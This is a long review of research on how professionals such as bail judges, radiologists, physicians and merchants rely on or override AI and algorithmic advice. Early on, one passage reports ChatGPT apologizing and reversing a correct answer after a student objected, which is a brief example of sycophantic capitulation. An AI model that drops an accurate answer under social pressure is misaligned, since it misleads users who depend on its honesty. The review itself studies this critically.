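When the passages agreed, nearly everyone gave up their own answer, even if it was right. Conflicting passages reduced switching by about a quarter, whether most passages were right or wrong. People became more skeptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The passages also gave them little help in judging, because Lee and colleagues had edited the text so that both answers came with similar supporting details. One participant was confident in the wrong answer because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

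Lee and colleagues see a benefit in conflicting passages because people who read two of them had higher comprehension scores after adjustment for factors such as the share of correct passages. The raw scores were similar, and people who read three passages showed no benefit.

Inconsistent answers don't always destroy trust. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who searched with ChatGPT reported more trust than people who used Google, even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) reports that students often catch inconsistent answers and respond with frustration or a request to fix them. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), one student describes a model that jumped between pin numbers, "contradicting itself constantly."

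Some contradictions appear only because the user objected. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* includes an example of ChatGPT apologizing and agreeing with a student's correction. Such a reversal may reflect the objection rather than uncertainty in the original answer. Asking again in a new conversation, without hinting at the expected answer, is a better test of whether the model's answer is stable.

### When is disagreement a warning?

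Many differences between answers are harmless. Lee and colleagues asked ChatGPT 20 questions several times, compared 60 pairs of answers and found five kinds of difference. The most common was a change of wording alone. In other cases, the main answer stayed the same but came with more details, different details or longer explanations of the same details. The fifth kind was a change in the main answer.

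A professional can ask whether the difference between two answers would change what they do. Suppose a lawyer asks for an appeal deadline. "Thirty days after the judgment" and "within 30 days of the judgment" usually lead to the same date. "Thirty days after the client receives the judgment" may lead to a different one, even though it looks like another rewording. Recognizing this takes legal knowledge, so experts should be better than laypeople at using inconsistency as a warning.

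Different answers can also mean that the question is unclear. Lee and colleagues mention that ChatGPT sometimes gave Japan and sometimes Hong Kong as the country with the highest life expectancy. They treat Hong Kong as the correct answer for 2023, but that depends on whether Hong Kong counts as a country. Asking a clearer question would help more here than distrusting the model.

When the question is clear and the main answer changes, at least one answer must be wrong. Agreement is then useful evidence too. Suppose someone asks a model 100 questions twice each. It knows the answer to 70 and gets them right both times. On the other 30 it guesses among five equally plausible answers, so it gives the same answer twice on about 6 of them:

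| | Questions | Share of first answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer twice | 76 | 94% |
| Different answers | 24 | 20% |
| All questions | 100 | 76% |

The user now knows which 24 answers to check first. This raises trust in some answers and lowers it in others, whereas general suspicion lowers trust in all of them. Software can make similar comparisons automatically. *Improving LLM Generations via Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement* (2024) found that comparing the content of several answers from the same model made its output more factual.

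The method fails when a model is consistently wrong. Suppose a law changed after the model's training, and the model gives the old rule every time on 20 of the 30 questions whose correct answers it hasn't learned. It guesses on the other 10. It will now give the same answer twice on 92 questions, but about 77% of those answers will be right, only slightly above its overall accuracy of 72%. Asking a hundred times wouldn't reveal those 20 errors. Agreement is also uninformative if the tool always picks the most likely words, because it will then repeat its guesses too.

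Asking a different AI can catch some of these errors. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and recorded which other websites they visited. People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while using web search didn't predict accuracy. But people chose whether and how to check, so those who asked another AI may have been better at finding answers anyway. The participants were also members of the public rather than professionals working in their own field.

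A second AI is much less useful if it shares the first one's mistakes. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had three copies of a model discuss moral questions until they reached a consensus. Their accuracy on 114 questions was about 88% without outside information, 72% when one copy received a false fact, and 55% when all three received it. A lawyer who gives two AI systems the same mistaken summary of a case should therefore expect them to agree more often than they are right.

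## Are professionals right when they override the AI?

It is often hard to tell from records of overrides whether professionals reject the right outputs, because the records show only the outcome of the choice that was made. When a defendant is jailed, for example, nobody learns what would have happened after release.

These missing outcomes can change the result. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared an algorithm with 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 98%, assuming every jailed defendant would have behaved well, to zero, assuming every one would have misbehaved.

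### Comparing judges with an algorithm

The city's algorithm was a simple points system based on things like age, criminal record and current charges. Judges saw risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Between October 2016 and March 2020, they overrode the recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

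Some judges override because they are more lenient than the algorithm's designers, which doesn't make them worse at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$$

Here *R*ⱼ is the share of defendants that judge *j* released, and *M*ⱼ is the share of those who then missed a court date or got arrested again. The last term is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A positive difference means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

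Court records show how often the defendants a judge released went on to misbehave. They can't give the same rate for the algorithm, because some of the people it would have released stayed in jail. The researchers filled this gap using the way the court assigns cases. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is on duty, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants. If one of these judges released everyone with a score below some cutoff, that judge's records would show how often defendants below the cutoff misbehave when free.

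Few judges release every defendant, so the researchers plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, drew a line through the points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. For all defendants together, this gave a misconduct rate of 14.7%. The researchers repeated the method for different cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

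### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate, while the other 10% did better than the algorithm. The average difference across all cases was 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, though the margin of error on that share runs from about 42% to 97%.

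The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides. A judge in that group may have made many good overrides but still done worse than the algorithm overall because the bad ones outweighed them.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. If the rate would have been 14.7% with everyone released, then only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved. That would mean the judges jailed people who were safer, on average, than those they released. The 9% is a rough figure, because an error of one point in the 14.7% changes it by about six points. Releasing everyone would still have led to slightly more misconduct, about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13.2, because more people would have been free.

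By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, though they may have had other aims. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse. Fear of blame may explain some of the unnecessary detention, but it doesn't make those decisions more accurate. A more cautious method, which didn't rely on drawing a straight line through the judges' data, put the share of judges who did worse at 87% or more.

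### What set the better judges apart

The better judges didn't override less often, and they weren't noticeably more experienced or more likely to have a law degree. Police work was the only background characteristic that clearly mattered. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so the differences weren't just luck.

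To explain the differences, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the information the algorithm had. The two groups used this information in almost the same way. But the better judges' real decisions were more accurate than the model's predictions of them, while the other judges' decisions were less accurate. So the better judges seem to have gained accuracy from facts the algorithm didn't use, and the others seem to have lost accuracy by trying to use such facts.

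The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which is a strong sign of risk. Their release rate for unrelated defendants also fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and finances, and less to race.

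Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and there are two further reasons for caution. Their "high-skill" group includes every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so some of those judges probably did worse. The better judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often. If those measures prevented misconduct, part of the judges' advantage came from managing defendants after release rather than from predicting risk.

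### When a fault makes the score wrong

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at spotting bad advice. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to "screen in", meaning send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 using government records. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool marks the case as a mandatory screen-in, which a worker can dismiss only with a supervisor's approval.

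The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to study how workers respond to wrong scores, since giving them false scores on purpose would be unethical. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the county introduced the tool.

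Workers screened in 66% of all the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake because of the fault. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Except among cases with the highest displayed scores, they were less successful at spotting scores that were too high.

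"True score" here means the score the tool would have given without the fault, and that score could also be wrong about a family. Investigators' decisions provide a separate check. After investigating, they offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, but to only 15% of the other families with displayed scores in that range. Outcomes are still unknown for the calls that workers dismissed, because nobody investigated those families.

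These results don't contradict the bail study. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones, not whether they made better decisions than a working algorithm would have made alone. Person A in the earlier example could tell right advice from wrong but still did worse than the AI, because they rejected too much good advice. Suppose one in ten mandatory marks was a mistake. At the observed rates, workers would have dismissed 34 of every 100 marked cases, and only about 4 of those 34 would have been marked by mistake. Some of the other 30 dismissals may have been sensible, since workers should consider more than the score.

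The workers apparently didn't discover the fault. They may have judged each family from the call and the county's records, which still showed the correct history. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to this information helped, as did the workers' experience of doing the job before the tool existed. The researchers couldn't test either explanation, and they point out that people hired after the tool arrived might do worse.

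### Knowing something the system doesn't

Medical records provide stronger evidence that professionals know things an algorithm doesn't. *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2019) studied Danish patients whose doctors suspected a urinary tract infection. The doctor can either prescribe antibiotics at once or wait two to four days for a laboratory to test for bacteria. The laboratory tests the sample in both cases, so researchers can see whether each patient had a bacterial infection. The results apply only to patients whom doctors chose to test.

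Ribers and Ullrich trained a model on patients' medical and personal records to predict whether a test would find a bacterial infection. They calculated what would have happened if doctors had waited for the test when the predicted risk was low, prescribed immediately when it was high, and used their own judgment in between. Antibiotic use would have fallen by 7.42% with no drop in the number of bacterial infections treated. A rule that used only the predictions would have brought no improvement. The doctors never saw the predictions, so the study doesn't measure overrides, but it suggests that doctors' judgment adds useful information to the predictions.

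Doctors can also tell apart patients with the same risk score. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, examined the records of 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard score, based on nine facts about each patient, helps doctors decide whom to admit to the hospital. At most values of the score, admitted patients were more likely to suffer a serious problem than patients with the same score whom doctors sent home. Examining the patients probably helped doctors judge who was at greater risk.

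Having extra information doesn't make a doctor better than the score overall. Alur and colleagues found that algorithmic scores were highly competitive with the doctors. It is also hard to work out which patients most need a doctor's opinion, because sorting them by all nine facts gives 669 groups, most with only a handful of people.

In business, too, people seem to help most where the system has little data. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a car-parts seller whose merchants could change a data-driven tool's recommendations. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the merchants overrode 71.24% of the recommendations, and profitability fell by 5.77%. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones, probably because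 the tool had little sales history for the newer products. The experiment measured profits, however, rather than what the merchants knew.

Even when professionals know something useful, they may override the AI for other reasons. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe research by Sun and colleagues on warehouses run by the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm recommended a box for each order. The algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. But workers also switched to larger boxes, possibly because these were easier to pack.

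### Choosing which overrides to allow

A company can solve the missing-outcome problem more directly than a court can by blocking some overrides at random and comparing the results. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind at the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm sets the discount on each product in each country, and managers can override it with a larger discount. The managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm can't easily detect, but they give a product the same discount in every country.

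Before the experiments, the researchers ranked the overrides using a forecast of how the human price and the algorithm's price would affect profit margins. The first experiment covered only the half that the forecast ranked lowest, and the managers didn't know about it. The second covered overrides of every quality. The table gives the effects of blocking overrides on the products that managers had tried to change:

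| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides blocked | Only from the lower-ranked half | Any |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear change |

The 237% figure is probably so large because the starting profit was small. But the direction of the effect is clear, and random assignment makes it unlikely that some other difference between the products caused it. In the second experiment, blocking the better-ranked half of overrides reduced profit. Blocking the other half seemed to increase it, though that result could be due to chance. The overall result of "no clear change" therefore combined good overrides with bad ones.

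These experiments provide the best evidence here that selectivity matters. They also show that a company can partly predict which overrides will be good. However, the forecast selected the overrides, so the experiments don't show that managers could have identified their own bad ones. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. If a manager cuts the price of last season's boots to clear them out, the company loses profit now but may avoid unsold boots later.

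Overriding selectively isn't the same as overriding rarely. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations made worse hires. Among the bail judges, however, the frequency of overrides had no clear relationship with performance. Telling the judges to override less often would have restricted the good ones as much as the bad.

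### Was it the officer's judgment or the extra supervision?

An override can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people released on parole in the state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Powell worked for the state agency that supervises people on parole. An algorithm scored each person's risk from 1 to 10 and recommended standard, high or specialized supervision, and parole officers could override the recommendation.

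The researchers studied 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cutoff between two levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and more lenient supervision for 941. Within three years, police had arrested 55% of the people supervised more strictly than recommended, 63% of those supervised more leniently and 62% of those whose officers followed the algorithm. After various adjustments for differences between the groups, stricter overrides were associated with arrest rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower. Lenient overrides were not associated with a statistically significant difference.

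Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers were good at picking people who would benefit from closer supervision. But closer supervision might have helped anyone. If it reduces arrests by six points for everybody, an officer who picked people at random would get the same result. To separate the effect of the officers' judgment from the effect of the supervision, researchers would have to compare people the officers picked with people who received the same extra supervision for some other reason.

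The officers didn't choose people for stricter supervision at random. Assamidanov and Powell argue that they picked riskier people, so the real benefit of stricter supervision may be larger than it looks. The data only partly support this. The people under stricter supervision had more arrests for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer felony, drug and property arrests, which could make them less likely to be arrested again.

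The lenient overrides may be more useful. After the fullest set of adjustments, the results are consistent with a range from about 3 percentage points fewer people arrested to 1 point more. If officers can relax supervision for some people at so little risk, the agency can use the time elsewhere. But this doesn't show that the officers chose the right people, since the agency might have been able to relax supervision for others too.

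### Can professionals learn from their overrides?

Professionals could get better at overriding if they knew which of their past overrides were right, but like researchers, they can't see what would have happened without the override. A Zalando manager sees how many boots sold at the discounted price, but not how many would have sold at the algorithm's price.

This can mislead people in both directions. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan model a doctor who learns the truth only by taking a biopsy. As described earlier, this doctor may never find out how good the machine is. The doctor may also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't.

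Danish doctors who send a urine sample to the laboratory find out within days whether the infection was bacterial. Ribers and Ullrich found that doctors who were better at choosing which patients to treat tended to send in more samples. That fits the idea that feedback builds skill, but good doctors may just order more tests, or use the results to treat patients better without learning anything for the next case. None of these studies gave some professionals more feedback than others, so we can only infer how feedback affects the quality of overrides.

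Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to misbehave. On its own, this feedback would show judges only where they had been too lenient, and could push them toward jailing more people. A court could instead compare each judge with the algorithm, as the researchers did, and let only the best judges override it. The researchers estimated that about one judge in ten did better than the algorithm, but they couldn't reliably identify which ones, because the judges averaged about 600 cases each, which was usually too few to measure one judge's performance.

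## How can the same professionals rely on AI too little and too much?

A professional who wrongly overrides an AI on one case may wrongly follow it on the next. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both mistakes in the same 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own.

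The physicians switched to the model's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64.3%) where they were wrong and it was right. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases (64.6%) where they were right and the model was wrong. So they missed 61 corrections and gave up 17 right answers. Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that the model alone was right about 87.5% of the time. The physicians would therefore have done better by copying all of its answers.

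Someone who moves halfway toward every recommendation, whatever its quality, relies too little on good advice and too much on bad advice. Radiologists seem to do something similar, though in a more complicated way.

### An AI that beat most radiologists but didn't help them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They saw each X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The AI, called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and had no access to the clinical history.

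For each possible abnormality, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad abnormalities, one in the lungs and one in the heart and central chest. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. In these two groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI's prediction.

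The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions shrank the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%, though the comparison slightly favors the history because the five specialists who set the right answers had seen it too.

Ignorance or dislike of the AI can't easily explain this result. Before they started, the radiologists read about the AI's performance and saw its output for 50 example patients. Only 16% said afterward that it was inaccurate. Carelessness is also unlikely, since the radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, and those who could earn a bonus for accuracy did no better.

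The AI's effect varied widely between cases, which the average doesn't show. The radiologists' estimates improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when the AI was unsure. Their estimates also improved when they had been unsure themselves, but got worse when they had been confident that nothing was there. A person who combines information correctly shouldn't do worse, on average, after receiving more of it, since they can ignore whatever is useless. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the AI's assessments with their own incorrectly.

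### Two ways to misjudge the AI's evidence

Agarwal and colleagues describe how people combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment using *odds*, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. The AI's evidence enters as a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the AI would make this prediction for a patient with the abnormality than for one without it. Their formula is

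$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

*b* is the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence, and *d* is the weight they give to their own. Both equal 1 when the person updates correctly. The person shows automation neglect if *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias if *b* is larger.

Someone who uses the right weights can still go wrong by using the wrong likelihood ratio. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken into account part of what the AI detects. The correct ratio includes only what the AI adds. Agarwal and colleagues call ignoring this overlap *signal dependence neglect*.

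Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9 taken alone. Most of that comes from a shadow the radiologist has already considered, so the ratio is only 2 once the shared evidence is allowed for. Here are four ways to respond:

| Response to the AI | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1/4 | 20% |
| Update correctly, with a ratio of 2 | 1/4 × 2 = 2/4 | 33% |
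| Give it full weight and ignore the overlap | 1/4 × 9 = 9/4 | 69% |
| Give it half weight and ignore the overlap | 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 | 43% |

In the last row, halving the weight on the logarithm means taking the square root of the ratio, which turns 9 into 3. This radiologist discounts the AI's advice heavily but still shifts their estimate by 23 percentage points, when 13 would have been right.

The real radiologists made both mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the model, and the best fit was one in which radiologists ignored the overlap, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.87. In the example, those weights give a final probability of about 35%, leaving aside a constant in the fitted model. This is almost correct because the two mistakes nearly cancel.

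These errors don't always cancel. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, that is evidence for the abnormality, since it is three times the usual risk. But the radiologist has noticed a suspicious shadow and already thinks the chance is 50%. Among patients whom the radiologist puts at 50% and the AI at 30%, perhaps 35% have the abnormality, so the radiologist should lower the estimate to 35%. If they instead treat the AI's 30% as new evidence for the abnormality, they raise the estimate to about 59%, even if they give that evidence a weight of only 0.26.

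The radiologists' estimates show this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to the AI's evidence:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Understates the AI's evidence | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
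| Overstates it | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| Reverses its direction | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

Multiplying each change by its share gives an improvement of about 2.7 points from the first row and a combined loss of about 2.7 points from the other two. These cancel out, so the AI had almost no effect on average accuracy even though it changed many estimates.

The two mistakes also need different remedies. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a person weighs their own evidence properly, giving the AI too little weight loses some of its benefit but never makes their decisions worse than having no AI. Ignoring the overlap can make their decisions worse than having no AI. Persuading these radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore improve the readings in the first row and further worsen those in the last.

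The formula describes the radiologists' estimates but not necessarily their reasoning. For example, they may have misunderstood the AI's percentages, a possibility Agarwal and colleagues leave open. The researchers also had to estimate how much the AI added to each radiologist's own information, and they hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance.

### Radiologist or AI, but rarely both

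Given how the radiologists actually behaved, Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. They weighed the cost of mistakes against about $10 for a radiologist's time.

For the lung abnormality, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed abnormality costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, and they should decide most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. Where the prediction did improve radiologists' estimates, the AI alone usually did even better. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should be decided by a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

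This calculation covers one abnormality at a time, but a radiologist who has to look at the X-ray for another reason saves little time when the AI decides about the lungs. The results come from an AI that outputs percentages, and Agarwal and colleagues say they may not hold for generative AI.

### Following advice that is wrong

Most psychologists study automation bias by observing whether people follow an automated system when it is wrong, which is easier to observe than the weights in the formula. A radiologist can therefore show automation neglect in the formula and automation bias by this measure, because even a small weight on bad advice can change a close decision.

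The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automation in aircraft cockpits, distinguished two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following wrong advice despite having contrary information, such as ordering a biopsy because software marked an obvious blood vessel. An *omission error* is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, such as missing a tumor that the software left unmarked. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies this distinction to clinicians.

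Lapses of attention are one explanation for both too little and too much reliance on AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced overreliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military to how people divide their attention. If a system is nearly always right, a busy person gains little from checking it and may stop. Skipping the check saves time in most cases, but the person misses the rare error.

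Inattention can't fully explain why people follow wrong advice, because they also follow it when the contrary evidence is right in front of them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, who treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

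| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
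| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug far more often to patients labeled highly sensitive and rated it more effective for those patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

By following the labels, the physicians made it harder to find out that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only three untreated patients for comparison. In both experiments, the ratings for this group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many physicians judged the drug by how often treated patients got better and didn't ask how many would have recovered anyway. People make that mistake without any AI, but here the labels determined which patients it affected most.

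Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable or had a more positive attitude to AI didn't follow its labels noticeably more than others did. Here too, stated trust was a poor predictor of reliance.

Following the labels made sense at first, because the physicians knew nothing else about the patients. Vinas and colleagues didn't tell them whether anyone had tested the AI, and think physicians might have given more weight to the recoveries if they had known the AI was experimental. In a clinic, doctors would also have a medical history and an examination to consider.

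Language models can mislead physicians too, even those trained to judge AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

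According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they must have lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points, which is a large drop given that some physicians never looked at the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none.

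Michael Bernstein, who ran the experiments on jurors, has also studied radiologists. He told AJMC that an AI's mistakes can lead radiologists to misread scans they had read correctly without it. He also said there is emerging evidence that AI makes radiologists more accurate overall. An AI can cause some errors and still improve overall accuracy if it is right often enough.

### How often does the AI have to be right?

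An experiment with less experienced physicians allows a rough estimate. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2020) asked 47 medical students and new doctors to decide whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease. Each participant diagnosed one patient from a chest scan alone. For two more patients, they also saw a table of lung measurements and an AI's diagnosis, which was right for one patient and wrong for the other. The researchers had told them the AI was 90% accurate.

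The diagnoses were right 77% of the time without the AI, 90% with correct advice from it, and 55% with wrong advice. Thirty-six participants started with the right diagnosis and then considered the wrong advice. At least 12 of them abandoned their diagnosis, even though the scan and the measurements both supported it.

If people respond the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, a tool that is right a share *q* of the time gives them an accuracy of

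$$0.905\,q + 0.545\,(1-q)$$

This is higher than their unaided 77% when *q* is above about 61%. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, they would get about 87% of diagnoses right, which is clearly better than they do unaided but slightly worse than the tool alone.

Jussupow and colleagues also asked participants to think aloud, and found that they judged both their own reasoning and the AI's as they worked. Participants often made mistakes when they based these judgments on general beliefs instead of the patient's data. One thought it would be stupid not to believe the system, since it had learned the task. Another tried to work out which lung measurement could have led the AI to its diagnosis, which at least brought them back to the patient's data.

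### Does experience protect people?

Among Jussupow and colleagues' participants, those with more training were no better at resisting wrong advice. But none of these 47 had more than a year of clinical experience, so we can infer little from this about senior doctors.

A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*, compared a wider range of experience. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested rating of how suspicious each one was. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

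| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap between the columns may come from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm. The test was also harsh, because the AI made no errors in the practice set and then had an error rate of 30%, and few hospitals would knowingly buy a tool with that error rate.

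Still, the most experienced group did best in both columns. If they had only been more suspicious of AI, they would probably have benefited less from its right suggestions. They seem to have been better at spotting wrong suggestions, probably because they could already read mammograms better. With only 27 radiologists in three groups, though, the exact differences are uncertain.

Other evidence suggests that expertise can also make people reject good advice. National security professionals did this in Logg and colleagues' experiment, and Medical Economics reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Experience can therefore make people better at spotting errors but also more inclined to reject all advice. Which effect matters more depends on how good the AI is.

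Experience is a poor predictor of who will benefit from AI. In a later analysis of the 227 radiologists' data, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues couldn't predict the effect of AI assistance from a radiologist's characteristics or unaided accuracy. A hospital that gave AI only to its junior radiologists might therefore miss those who would benefit most.

### How general is the failure?

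People who work with AI can fall short in two ways that are easy to confuse. They may do no better than they would alone, or they may do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone. The second failure is more common than the first, which is unusual but did occur among the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports differences in standard deviations to compare results across tasks. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

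The result depended heavily on whether the humans or the AI did better alone. When the humans were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

Cabrera and colleagues used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone.

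By a rough calculation, people handled disagreements with the AI better on birds than on hotel reviews. The calculation assumes that people's errors were independent of the AI's and that they kept any answer the AI agreed with. On these assumptions, when either the person or the AI was right but not both, people chose the right answer about 86% of the time on birds and about 60% on hotel reviews. Always siding with the AI in those hotel review cases would have been right 69% of the time.

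The combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27 when people chose among set options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19, although that gain could be due to chance. Most professional decisions in hospitals and courts resemble the first type of task. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how most hospitals and courts use AI.

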